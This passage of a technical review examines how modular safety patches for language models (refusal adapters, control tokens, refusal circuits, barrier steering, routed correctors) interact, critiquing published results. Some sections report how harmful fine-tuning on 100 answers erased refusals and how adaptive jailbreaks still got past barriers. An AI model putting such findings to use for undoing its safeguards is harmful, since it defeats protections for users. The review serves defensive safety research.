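Next, they fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, in a separate run, on 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace and measured how much of the update's effect remained. They repeated this with random subspaces of the same size as controls. If the candidate subspace held only safety, it should preserve more of the effect of the harmful training than a random subspace does, but no more of the effect of the mathematics training.

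The candidate subspace preserved both effects better. The table shows the share of each effect that remained, calculated from the published scores for subspaces with half of all directions. Mathematics scores are accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness scores are GPT-4o-mini's ratings from 1 to 5.

| Model | Mathematics gain kept, candidate | Random | Rise in harmfulness kept, candidate | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
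| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect, and that the directions do not encode safety as such. The figures only partly support this. In four of the five models, the candidate subspace's advantage over a random one was larger for harmfulness than for mathematics, so the directions may be partly specific to safety. The mathematics shares are rough, though, since Qwen2.5-7B gained only seven points in total.

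The researchers could not use this tendency to filter out harm. They trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they deleted random directions, and the mathematics score fell faster.

They also compared the updates with one another. If the columns of Q and R are the k₁ and k₂ strongest directions of two updates, the overlap is

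‖QᵀR‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖QᵀR‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space score about max(k₁, k₂)/d, a baseline that Mou and colleagues' cosines lack. All pairs of updates scored above chance. The harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update, although one would expect it to overlap most with the alignment update that it undid. Both runs started from the same aligned model, which may explain some of this. But when the researchers used models trained only for safety, the safety update also overlapped more with mathematics than with harm.

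Ponkshe and colleagues' comparison of activations is less convincing. At the last token, the activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for mathematics problems. But two groups of activations can occupy the same subspace and still be separated along one direction within it, and steering vectors depend on such differences. The researchers accept that steering works, but they regard it as local control of one particular model, not proof of a stable subspace used only for safety.

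They tested only linear subspaces, so safety may still be easier to isolate in another representation. The 2025 paper *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a much larger set. It reports that safety features are separable in this representation, although they are entangled with unrelated concepts in the ordinary activations.

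### Repairing refusal with a single example

Safety training may need few directions even if it shares them with other abilities. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful answers, which raised attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained each damaged model for ten passes on a single refusal to a question about bypassing security checks. Attack success fell to zero on Llama, and from above 98% to 16% on Mistral-7B and 10% on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below the rates before the harmful fine-tuning.

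To explain this, the researchers applied SVD to the safety gradient, the direction in which a safety example pushes the weights. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the 20 strongest directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size. An update limited to 20 directions restored refusals.

Some of this concentration follows from arithmetic. For one weight matrix, the gradient from a single example cannot have a higher rank than the number of tokens in the example, so any short text, such as a one-line recipe, would also give a low-rank gradient. The published figures cover only safety examples, so they cannot show that refusal needs fewer directions than other behaviours. The models had also learned to refuse before the researchers damaged them, so the example may have restored refusal rather than taught it. Even if refusal needs only 20 directions, mathematics may use the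 same ones.

On a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, a single refusal about privacy cut attack success across all types of harmful request from 95.2% to 1.2%, and a single refusal about malware cut it to 16.4%. A vendor's separate refusal patches for privacy and malware may therefore do much the same thing.

### Refusal circuits

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons instead of directions. They started with Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B before any safety training, when the models already refused some harmful requests. For each model, they trained on/off switches for the feed-forward neurons. The training favoured a small group that produces refusals when all other feed-forward neurons are off, and whose removal makes the model comply. They call this group a refusal circuit.

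The circuits contained less than 1% of each model's parameters. On their own, they refused every harmful request in a separate test set, and the models refused none once the circuits were removed. Removing the circuit from Llama-3-8B raised attack success on HarmBench from 48% to 91%, a far larger increase than removing the same number of random neurons caused. The refusal test used only harmful requests, so it shows that these neurons can produce a refusal, but not that they can do the harder task of recognising harm.

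A model has more than one such circuit. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same model, two circuits shared on average only 26% of the neurons that appeared in either, or about 41% of each circuit if they were the same size. The circuits also changed during safety training, and after several checkpoints their overlap with the original circuit was about 60%.

The researchers then trained safety adapters that could change only the circuit's neurons, and compared them with adapters limited to the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives attack success on HarmBench, with the trained results averaged over four runs.

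| Model | Before training | Random neurons | Refusal circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 20.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0% | 19.8% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 39.6% | 12.6% | 5.4% |

Choosing the right neurons helped, but changing random ones still achieved about 60% to 80% of the reduction and preserved general ability equally well. In one comparison on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary adapter lowered the GSM8K score by 4.6 points, the circuit adapter by 1.4 and the random one by 1.3. The model seems to have kept its mathematical ability because few neurons were changed, regardless of which ones.

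### What this means for two patches

The two sides' results are compatible because they measured different things. Mou and colleagues compared an adapter with the base model's strongest directions, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates from full fine-tuning with one another. Mou and colleagues also found high overlap when they trained all the weights.

A patch that is orthogonal to the base model can still conflict with another patch. In the three-dimensional example, two patches with a = (0, 0, 1) and opposite outputs would not affect inputs in the plane, but they would cancel each other. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 512 rank-8 adapters with no input direction in common, but ordinary training does not enforce this separation. O-LoRA does, by making each new adapter orthogonal to earlier ones. According to *SafeAnchor* (2026), O-LoRA prevents interference between tasks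 but has no mechanism for protecting a behaviour such as safety.

Orthogonality between patches may not be enough either. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained two adapters for Qwen2.5-7B in each of eight professional domains, one with only domain data and one with safety data mixed in. The difference between the two adapters is the safety correction for that domain. The corrections for different domains had an average cosine similarity of 0.028, which is low but still tens of times what random updates of that size would give. Without repeat runs for the same domain, it is unclear how much the corrections differ because of the domain itself.

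The effect on activations was much more uniform than the weight changes. The researchers trained a network to convert unsafe adapters into safe ones and tested it on an adapter left out of its training data. The conversion moved activations along the model's refusal direction by 36.7 units on harmful prompts and 6.1 on harmless ones. Weight changes that look almost unrelated can apparently move activations along the same direction, where two patches could reinforce or oppose each other.

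Experiments with image models also give mixed support for keeping adapters orthogonal. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merged adapters became less accurate on visual tasks as they became less orthogonal. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) used random masking to make the outputs of paired image-generation adapters orthogonal. Viewers preferred this method to ordinary random masking in only 53% of comparisons, and they preferred simply adding the adapters together to either method.

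The findings therefore answer different questions for a vendor:

| Finding | Bears on general ability | Bears on combining patches |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal adapters avoid the base model's strongest directions | Yes | No |
| Changing few neurons costs little mathematics | Yes | No |
| New directions from LoRA cause forgetting | Yes | When patches are trained in sequence |
| Updates for safety, harm and mathematics overlap | Yes | Yes, most directly for full-weight patches |
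| One refusal restores refusals of other kinds | No | Yes, for patches against similar requests |
| A model has several partly different refusal circuits | No | Possibly, if patches can use different circuits |
| Dissimilar weight changes can share a refusal direction | No | Yes |

Mou and colleagues came closest to testing several safety patches when they split their 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and added one group per round. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while MMLU stayed within a point of its original score. But all three rounds taught refusal, so they were unlikely to conflict, and the researchers did not measure the overlap between them. A vendor with finished toxicity and bias adapters could measure the overlap between them with little compute by comparing their input and output directions.

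## Training patches to work together

A vendor that finds two patches in conflict can change how it trains them. The methods differ in how much the trainer of one patch must know about the others. They range from a single team training every patch together to separate teams sharing only the base model and a rule for combining their finished patches.

### Control tokens trained in combination

When Peng and colleagues trained control tokens separately for each subject, correct refusals fell to about half as soon as two subjects were active. Their method, MOSAIC, trains the tokens in the combinations that operators will later use:

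1. Each category c gets its own block of learned vectors z_c, and the base model stays frozen.
2. For each training example, the trainer picks a set S of active categories and puts their blocks in front of the request x.
3. If x belongs to an active category, the tokens learn to produce a fixed refusal.
4. If it does not, the tokens learn to leave the base model's answer alone.

The fourth step covers ordinary requests and also requests about inactive categories, such as a question about betting when only alcohol is blocked. For these, the trainer minimises

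L = L_LM + λ KL( π_M(·|x) ‖ π_M(·|[z_S; x]) )

L_LM is the usual imitation loss on a normal answer. The second term, a KL divergence, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the control tokens. The imitation loss scores only the sample answer's next token at each position, while the KL term covers the whole distribution. The KL term needs no extra labels because the teacher is the same frozen model without the control tokens.

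Five categories have 31 possible combinations: five single categories, ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and the full set. That number roughly doubles with every new category, so Peng and colleagues fix a budget for each number of active categories and divide it among the combinations of that size. They allow up to 100 refusal examples per combination, but no group of equal-sized combinations may receive more in total than the single categories do. By that rule, the training set grows as follows, with as many harmless examples again:

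| Categories | Combinations | Refusal examples at 100 each | With the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 3,100 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 102,300 | 9,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 105 million | 38,100 |

With five categories, the only number Peng and colleagues tested, the budget saves about a third of the examples. It saves far more with more categories, but each set of categories then gets fewer training examples. With ten categories, each set of five would get about four refusal examples. With twenty, 184,756 sets of ten would share 2,000 examples, so almost none of those sets would appear in training and the tokens would have to generalise to the rest.

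The main results compare five control tokens per category with a LoRA adapter and with a written instruction that lists the forbidden subjects. Each cell gives the percentage of correct refusals, then the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model and active categories | Control tokens | LoRA | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one | 99.8 / 4.3 | 99.4 / 7.3 | 76.7 / 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two | 99.8 / 4.3 | 99.5 / 6.6 | 62.0 / 13.6 |
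| Llama-3.1-8B, three | 100 / 2.0 | 98.3 / 6.3 | 51.7 / 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four | 100 / 1.8 | 98.9 / 6.1 | 44.5 / 13.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, one | 99.6 / 8.4 | 99.1 / 10.3 | 61.7 / 12.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, two | 99.3 / 3.3 | 98.8 / 7.4 | 51.3 / 10.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, three | 99.8 / 3.3 | 99.1 / 5.4 | 48.8 / 13.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, four | 99.9 / 2.9 | 98.9 / 5.2 | 41.9 / 12.3 |

With the tokens, the models refuse about as reliably as they do with the adapter and make fewer needless refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, the tokens use 20,480 parameters per category, compared with 33.6 million for the adapter. MMLU scores barely changed on that model and fell by about one point on Llama-3.2-3B.

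Wrong refusals become rarer as more categories are switched on. Peng and colleagues suggest that the tokens learn a more precise boundary from richer combinations, but the mix of test requests could produce the same trend. The test set has 100 requests for each category and 100 neutral ones. With one category active, 400 of the 500 requests that the model should answer concern other sensitive subjects, compared with 100 of 200 when four are active. If the tokens mostly cause wrong refusals on those other subjects, the rate will fall as categories are added even if the boundary stays the same.

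The effect of the weight λ is also odd. Refusals stayed near 100% for values from 0.4 to 1.6, while wrong refusals were rarest between 0.8 and 1.2. Since λ multiplies the term that protects harmless answers, one would expect wrong refusals to keep falling as it grows. The paper explains the result by treating a large λ as a stronger push towards refusal, which doesn't match the formula.

The most useful experiment for a vendor adds categories later. Peng and colleagues started with tokens for two categories, kept those tokens fixed and trained new tokens for the added categories.

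| Tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, correct / wrong refusals | Llama-3.2-3B, correct / wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| First two categories | 99.8 / 4.3 | 99.3 / 3.3 |
| One category added | 99.4 / 2.1 | 99.5 / 3.4 |
| Two added together | 99.6 / 2.3 | 99.4 / 3.6 |
| Two added one after the other | 99.8 / 2.8 | 99.3 / 4.2 |

The new tokens were presumably trained alongside the old ones. If so, the team that adds a category needs a copy of the existing tokens, but the teams that made those tokens don't have to do anything. This requires much less of the teams than training everything at once.

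It is uncertain how far this carries over to serious risks. The experiment covered mild subjects, such as alcohol and betting, and nobody tried to get around the tokens. The test set has only 600 items, so a score of 99.8% for single categories probably means one miss in 500. All five categories also call for the same fixed refusal, whereas a toxicity patch and a gender-bias patch have to change the writing in different ways. MOSAIC has not been tested on that problem.

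### A trained connector between finished tokens

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) train a way to combine modules without changing the modules themselves. They first train one token per behaviour, so that the frozen model given the token matches the probabilities it produces when given a written instruction, such as "Answer in French". They then freeze these tokens and train a connector token, which goes between two of them and stands for "and". A penalty keeps the connector perpendicular to the behaviour tokens so that it does not become a copy of one of them.

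The 15 behaviours concern language, length, letter case and number of sentences, which a program can check. Four of them, including German and title case, never appeared in the connector's training. The table gives the percentage of answers from Qwen3-8B that satisfied every requested behaviour. "New" combinations include at least one of those four.

| Qwen3-8B | Two familiar | Two, new | Three familiar | Three, new |
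|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| The ordinary word "and" between them | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Trained connector | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |

The connector had trained only on pairs, yet it helped most with triples. It also made order matter less. Swapping two adjacent tokens changed accuracy by 25 points on average, but only 5 points when the connector stood between them. Written instructions involve no training on pairs, yet their scores drop by almost as much or more on new combinations, so the lower scores there do not simply reflect a failure to generalise. German in title case, for example, is awkward for any method because German already capitalises its nouns.

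On Llama-3-8B the connector did no better than written instructions, with 67.0% against 67.8% on new pairs. So the advantage depends on the model.

This design suits separate teams, because each could publish a frozen token and whoever assembles the product could train the connector. But the two requirements in a request for French in under 50 words apply to the whole answer and can be satisfied at once. A safety patch has to do nothing on most requests and take over on a few, and Radevski and colleagues did not test behaviours of that kind. Their tokens also worked fairly well side by side, unlike MOSAIC's separately trained ones. This is consistent with the suspicion that MOSAIC's tokens clash because each has also learned to keep the model answering questions about the other tokens' subjects.

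### Training in successive rounds

Vendors rarely know all their risks at the start, so it is more natural to train for each one as it turns up. Mou and colleagues simulated this with three rounds of safety training, each on new types of jailbreak. The table shows attack success on WildJailbreak for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column comes from their separate experiment, which trained on all the types in one run.

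| Qwen2.5-7B | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, adapter | 40.05% | 32.55% | 21.70% | 14.55% | 7.80% |
| Attack success, full-weight DPO | 40.05% | 33.45% | 22.90% | 21.35% | 15.95% |
| MMLU, adapter | 70.43 | 70.18 | 70.00 | 69.83 | 69.47 |

Every round made the model safer and barely reduced its general knowledge. The paper presents this as steady progress, but the last column shows that after three rounds, attacks succeeded nearly twice as often as after a single run on everything. Llama-3.1-8B also shows a gap, though at much lower attack success rates, with 1.50% after three rounds against 0.45% after the single run. Full-weight DPO had a worse problem on that model, lowering MMLU from 54.5 to 44.7 by the third round, with most of the drop in that round.

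Forgetting could explain part of the gap. The published scores do not show whether it does, because they combine all the test attacks, and gains on the third group of jailbreaks could mask a loss on the first. The test also favours successive training, because each round of refusal training reinforced the previous one. Arif and colleagues' prefix, trained to reduce toxicity and then gender bias, had no such reinforcement and lost part of its protection against toxicity.

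Replay is the standard remedy for such forgetting. The trainer keeps examples from earlier risks and mixes them into later training:

L = (1 − ρ) · L_new + ρ · L_old

where ρ is the share of old examples. The old examples push back whenever an update for the new risk starts to undo the old behaviour. Replay is easy to add to any of the training methods described so far, and it protects only what the stored examples cover.

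Replay also gets diluted as patches accumulate. With 4,000 examples per round and half of them replayed, one earlier risk gets 2,000 examples, but nine earlier risks get about 222 each. A vendor can let the training set grow, but then every new patch takes more training than the last. Replay also requires the earlier team's data. For patches against serious harm, that means sharing collections of dangerous requests, which companies may be unwilling or unable to do. Even with replay, the stacked prefixes of Arif and colleagues lost most of their toxicity protection.

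### Protecting an earlier defence during later training

A trainer can protect the internal changes from an earlier defence instead of rehearsing old answers. Meng, Chen and colleagues do this with Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention, which builds on their finding that a harmful second defence often pushes the model's activations back along the direction the first had moved them.

Let a be the first defence's shift along that direction for a stored example, and b the shift so far in the second round of training. At each layer that supported the first defence, the trainer computes

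P = Σ max(0, −ab)² / Σ a²

summed over a batch of stored examples, and adds a weighted total of these penalties to the second defence's own loss. Layers get more weight if undoing the first shift there did more damage to the protection.

Suppose the first defence moved an activation by a = −2 and the second moves it by b = +1. Then −ab is 2, and the penalty for this example is 4/4 = 1. If the second defence moves it by +0.5 instead, the penalty is 0.25. A move of −1 adds no penalty because it goes the same way as the first defence, and movement perpendicular to the direction adds none either. For a single example, the a² cancels, so the penalty for an opposing move is b². Over a batch, the examples that the first defence moved furthest count most.

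The researchers tried the method on six conflicts. The Relative Regression Rate is the share of the first defence's benefit that the second one reverses.

| Model | Defences in order | Rate, unprotected | Rate, with penalty | Second defence's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO, RMU | 0.310 | −0.053 | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO, NPO | 0.228 | −0.434 | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | DPO, NPO | 0.697 | 0.000 | 96.9% |
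| Gemma-7B | CAT, NPO | 0.222 | −0.439 | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO, CAT | 0.045 | 0.000 | 100.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unbias, CAT | 0.526 | −0.077 | 100.9% |

The loss vanished in all six cases, and in two of them the first defence became more than 40% stronger than before. The second defence kept nearly all of its effect. These are the best reported results for making defences against different risks coexist, but the evidence is limited. Each case is a single training run, chosen from the 11 that the researchers had already analysed. The stored examples come from the same datasets as the evaluation, and the rates appear to cover the full sets, so the model may have trained on some of the prompts later used to test it.

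It is also unclear why the method works so well. On Gemma-2-2B, the second defence had barely opposed the shift made by the first, yet the penalty removed a 70% loss. Perhaps the penalty keeps the model from changing in places that matter. Plain replay of the same examples might work as well, but the six-case comparison tests the method only against unprotected training.

Meng, Cong and colleagues protect neurons instead of directions. Their method, Conflict-Aware Freezing, keeps the original weights of the feed-forward neurons that they had found to have opposite effects on two risks. For each neuron, these weights are one row in each of two of the layer's matrices and one column in a third. The trainer updates all the other weights as usual until the defence meets the same target as before.

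They tested five cases. Higher scores mean more risk.

| Model and defence | Risk to protect | Neurons frozen | Before | Ordinary training | With freezing | Rise undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Departure from human privacy judgements | 52 | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Help with illegal acts | 83 | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Departure from human privacy judgements | 82 | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 78% |
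| Gemma-2-2B, Unbias | Departure from human privacy judgements | 165 | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | Failure to recognise bias | 82 | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100% |

Only 83 of Llama-3.2-1B's roughly 131,000 feed-forward neurons are frozen, or about 0.06%, and MMLU scores stayed within 0.7 points of the original models. The last case is too small to mean much, since the rise was only 0.009. The 196% for Gemma-2-2B goes beyond preventing harm, and ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of it. Freezing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would be a useful comparison, especially since random neurons did surprisingly well in the refusal-circuit experiments.

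A frozen neuron can still behave differently, because the inputs it receives from earlier layers can change even though its weights do not. This may be why the first three cases recovered only partly.

The idea works for a detachable patch if the patch is an adapter. The trainer keeps the matching rows of B at zero for two of the matrices and the matching column of A at zero for the third. A prefix has no weights inside the layer to freeze, so it would need something like the directional penalty.

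The penalty needs the model from before and after the first defence, plus examples of the first risk. Freezing needs prompts that reveal both risks but no earlier defence, and it works only for a side effect that the vendor thought to look for. With ten risks, the vendor would have to search 45 pairs for neurons to freeze, and nobody has tested freezing the neurons for many pairs at once.

### Barriers with a common rule

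Separate teams would have the most freedom if they could build modules without seeing each other's work and then combine them with a fixed formula. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. Its modules, called barriers, are small neural networks that read the base model's activations at one layer and return a number, which is negative if the state is unsafe and zero or higher if it is safe.

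To train a barrier, a team collects the model's answers to risky prompts and has a classifier label each answer safe or unsafe. Every token's activation gets the label of the whole answer, so a few hundred prompts produce over 100,000 examples. While the model writes, the software checks the barriers at every token and adjusts the activations if any barrier classifies them as unsafe.

With K barriers b₁ to b_K and a safety threshold of zero, the combined barrier is

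B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ b_k(h))

B is a smooth approximation of the minimum that never exceeds the lowest b_k, so if B is at least zero, every barrier is satisfied. A larger κ brings B closer to the true minimum. For two barriers at 0.5 and 0.2, κ = 100 gives B = 0.20, the true minimum, and κ = 10 gives 0.195. But κ = 1 gives −0.35, so the state is classed as unsafe even though both barriers are satisfied.

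To correct a state h, let g be the gradient of B, the direction in which B rises fastest, and u₀ the change in h since the previous token. The smallest sufficient correction is

h′ = h + g · max(0, −αB − g·u₀) / ‖g‖²

where α sets the steering strength. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the correction changes direction and size with every token.

Tran and colleagues prove that this update keeps a safe state safe and moves an unsafe one towards safety. If the violation is V before the step, it is at most V·e^(−α) afterwards. The guaranteed reduction per step is only 1% at α = 0.01, the setting in their main tests, and 63% at α = 1. The proof assumes that the barriers are smooth, which their design ensures, and that activations change approximately linearly over one step.

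The larger assumption is that the barriers have learned to recognise harmful answers. The theorem covers only their outputs, so a barrier that fails to recognise a harmful answer will certify it as safe. Attackers who adapt to the defence look for such gaps. In the main tests, standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 1.3% of the time on four models, but an adaptive attack still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, down from 70%. On Llama-2-7B, its success rate fell from 72% to 1.6%.

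To test separate training, the researchers trained 14 barriers for Qwen2-1.5B, each on a different category of harm, and combined them without further training. They measured harmful answers on 1,120 new prompts covering all 14 categories.

| Qwen2-1.5B | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No barrier | 22.77% |
| One barrier, average of 14 | 4.74% |
| Best single barrier | 2.95% |
| All 14, each constraint enforced directly | 1.82% |
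| All 14, combined formula, κ = 0.01 | 0.86% |
| All 14, combined formula, κ = 1 | 4.26% |
| All 14, combined formula, κ = 50 | 7.59% |

The headline result of 0.86% may be less impressive than it looks, because B can never exceed the barriers' average output minus ln(K)/κ. With 14 barriers and κ = 0.01, the amount subtracted is 264. Unless the barriers' outputs are that large, B is always far below zero, and the software will make a huge correction whenever it acts. A larger κ brings B closer to the real minimum, as the theorem is supposed to do, but the combination then did worse than a typical barrier alone.

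A very large correction can also lower the harmful rate by ruining the text. The composition test used α = 1 and measured only harmful answers. In a separate test on the same model with four barriers, α = 1 raised needless refusals from 28% to 77% and cut MMLU from 55.7 to 37.8. On Gemma-2-9B, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut MMLU from 71 to 44. The model that reached the 0.86% harmful rate may therefore have lost much of its usefulness.

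The 1.82% is better evidence that separately trained barriers can work together, because enforcing each constraint directly doesn't use κ. The result is better than that of any barrier alone, though it used the same strong setting of α. With only four barriers, the direct method took 34 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 2.4 for the formula.

### The price of joint training

Training patches together removes much of their appeal, because a team can no longer build, test and ship its patch without waiting for the others. If ten patches are trained jointly, fixing a fault in one means retraining all ten, or at least retesting them. A customer that wants its own patch, such as a recruitment firm with strict rules on gendered language, has to give its data to the vendor or get the vendor's data.

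| Method | What a team needs from the others | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Joint control tokens | All categories' data, at the same time | Five mild categories of refusal |
| Control tokens added later | Probably the finished tokens | One or two categories added to two |
| Trained connector | Nothing; the assembler needs the finished tokens | Language, length and format |
| Replay | Training examples for earlier risks | Toxicity, bias and harmful requests, with poor results |
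| Directional penalty | Earlier models and examples of the earlier risk | Six conflicts between different risks |
| Freezing | Prompts for each risk to protect | Five side effects on different risks |
| Combined barriers | The same base model, layer and output scale | 14 categories of harm on one small model |

Only the connector and the barriers let teams work without each other's data or modules. Teams building barriers still need to agree on some things in advance, because a barrier with larger outputs than the rest will distort the combined formula, much as an oversized adapter dominates a plain sum. Barriers are also large for patches. Each has about 5.9 million parameters on Qwen2-1.5B, so 14 of them add over 5% to the model's size.

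The methods that offer the most independence have the weakest evidence for combining different kinds of safety behaviour. The connector has no safety results. The barriers, like MOSAIC's tokens and Mou and colleagues' rounds, all push the model away from harmful answers, so they are unlikely to conflict. The remedies that did reconcile different risks, such as privacy and bias, require knowledge of the other risk and usually of the other defence. A company that owns both its toxicity and bias patches can supply that knowledge and should probably use it, but two vendors who have never communicated cannot.

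## Choosing which module runs on each request

Vendors who cannot coordinate their training can still avoid many conflicts if the software runs only the module that each request needs. A toxicity patch and a bias patch then seldom act on the same answer. MOSAIC's control tokens, by contrast, have to work together because an operator can switch on several sets for every request. Running one module at a time requires a component that selects the module, and it will sometimes select the wrong one.

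### Six correctors behind a router

At IBM and the University of California, Santa Cruz, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, built a system that checks answers instead of requests:

1. The base model, a 2- or 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 3.3, answers the user.
2. The software appends a short marker that switches on the router, an adapter that classifies the harm in the answer.
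3. If the router finds no harm, the user gets the original answer.
4. Otherwise, the software replaces the router's marker with that of the matching corrector, another adapter, which rewrites the answer.

The six correctors cover social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, violence and a general category called "harm". The researchers trained them on pairs of unsafe and safe answers from three public datasets: BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA. A separate IBM model, Granite Guardian, supplied the harm labels for the router.

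### Activated LoRA

This sequence would be slow with ordinary LoRA adapters. For every token, an attention layer computes a key, which later tokens use to find relevant positions, and a value, which holds the information they retrieve. A server stores both so it processes each token only once. An ordinary adapter changes the matrices that produce the keys and values, so the server has to reprocess the whole conversation whenever it switches adapters. Switching a soft prefix on or off causes the same problem, because every later token can attend to the prefix.

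Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by applying the adapter only from a chosen token onwards. Let X₁ be a layer's inputs before that token and X₂ its inputs from that token on, with one row per token. The keys are then

K = [X₁W; X₂(W + Δ)]

where W is the base model's key matrix and Δ is the adapter's update. Queries and values work the same way. Earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the adapter has no effect on anything before the switch. The stored keys and values are exactly the ones it needs, and the router and all six correctors can share them.

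Suppose the server has stored T tokens and the marker adds n more. Producing the adapter's first token takes on the order of T·n operations, compared with (T + n)² for an ordinary adapter. With T = 10,000 and n = 10, that is about 100,000 operations instead of 100 million. Measured gains are smaller because the server still has to generate the adapter's output. Li, Greenewald and colleagues tested models of 8 to 123 billion parameters in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025). They found that a 16-token check ran up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA, with the largest gains on prompts of 65,000 tokens.

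The base model cannot reuse the keys and values of text that an adapter has written, so it has to process that text again before the next turn. This takes little compute for a one-word verdict and more for a long answer rewritten by a corrector.

Activated adapters also can't learn as much, because they cannot change how the model processes the conversation, and they sometimes need a higher rank. Greenewald and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA scored only 0.6 points higher on average across seven tasks and four models, but some results differed widely. On a Hindi task, the activated adapter for Llama 3.1 8B scored 35% and the ordinary one 86%. A jailbreak detector for Granite 3.2 8B caught 86.3% of attacks as an activated adapter and 89.8% as an ordinary one. The activated version therefore missed about a third more attacks, though the researchers call the difference very small.

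### Routing and correction results

Campbell and colleagues report an F1 score above 80% for the router. F1 combines precision (the share of the router's assignments to a class that are correct) with recall (the share of that class it finds). A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with written instructions did about as well on two of the three datasets. The reference labels came from another model, Granite Guardian, so the score measures agreement with that model. The test answers came from the unsafe side of each dataset, so the score is weak evidence of how often the router would send a harmless answer to be rewritten.

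The researchers trained the correctors first and froze them while training the router, trained the correctors first and then kept training them alongside the router, or trained everything together from the start. Routing was about equally good in all three cases because the router's loss does not depend on the correctors.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the corrections by comparing each rewritten answer with the harmful original. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the rewritten answers won, as an unweighted average across the six harms.

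| Granite 3.3 2B | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with a written instruction | 95.3% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Each corrector alone, on its own harm | 96.3% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Router with frozen correctors | 85.2% | 91.3% | 96.7% |
| Router with correctors that keep changing | 75.2% | 78.0% | 94.8% |
| Everything trained from the start | 84.0% | 84.8% | 98.5% |

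According to this judge, none of the routed systems did better than the untrained model instructed to remove the harm. According to a second judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the router with frozen correctors did slightly better than that baseline on HarmfulQA but worse on the other two datasets. The correctors did well alone, so wrong routing may explain some of the drop from 96% to 85% on BeaverTails, but the experiment does not measure its effect separately.

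The test is also easy to pass, because a rewritten answer only has to be better than a harmful one, and a bare refusal would often be enough.

Freezing the correctors is most practical for separate vendors, since each can supply a finished module. Freezing them also gave the best results on two of the three datasets with the 2-billion-parameter model, but training everything from the start did best on BeaverTails with the 8-billion-parameter model.

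The comparison with ordinary LoRA covers only speed. Over a five-turn conversation, the time before the first token stayed constant with activated adapters and rose with ordinary ones. The paper's overall speed-up of 7 to 20 times is a projection based on earlier work by Greenewald and colleagues. Even with fast switching, the user must either wait until the router has checked the complete answer or see any harmful version first. A flagged answer takes roughly twice as long because the model writes it twice.

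### An answer with two harms

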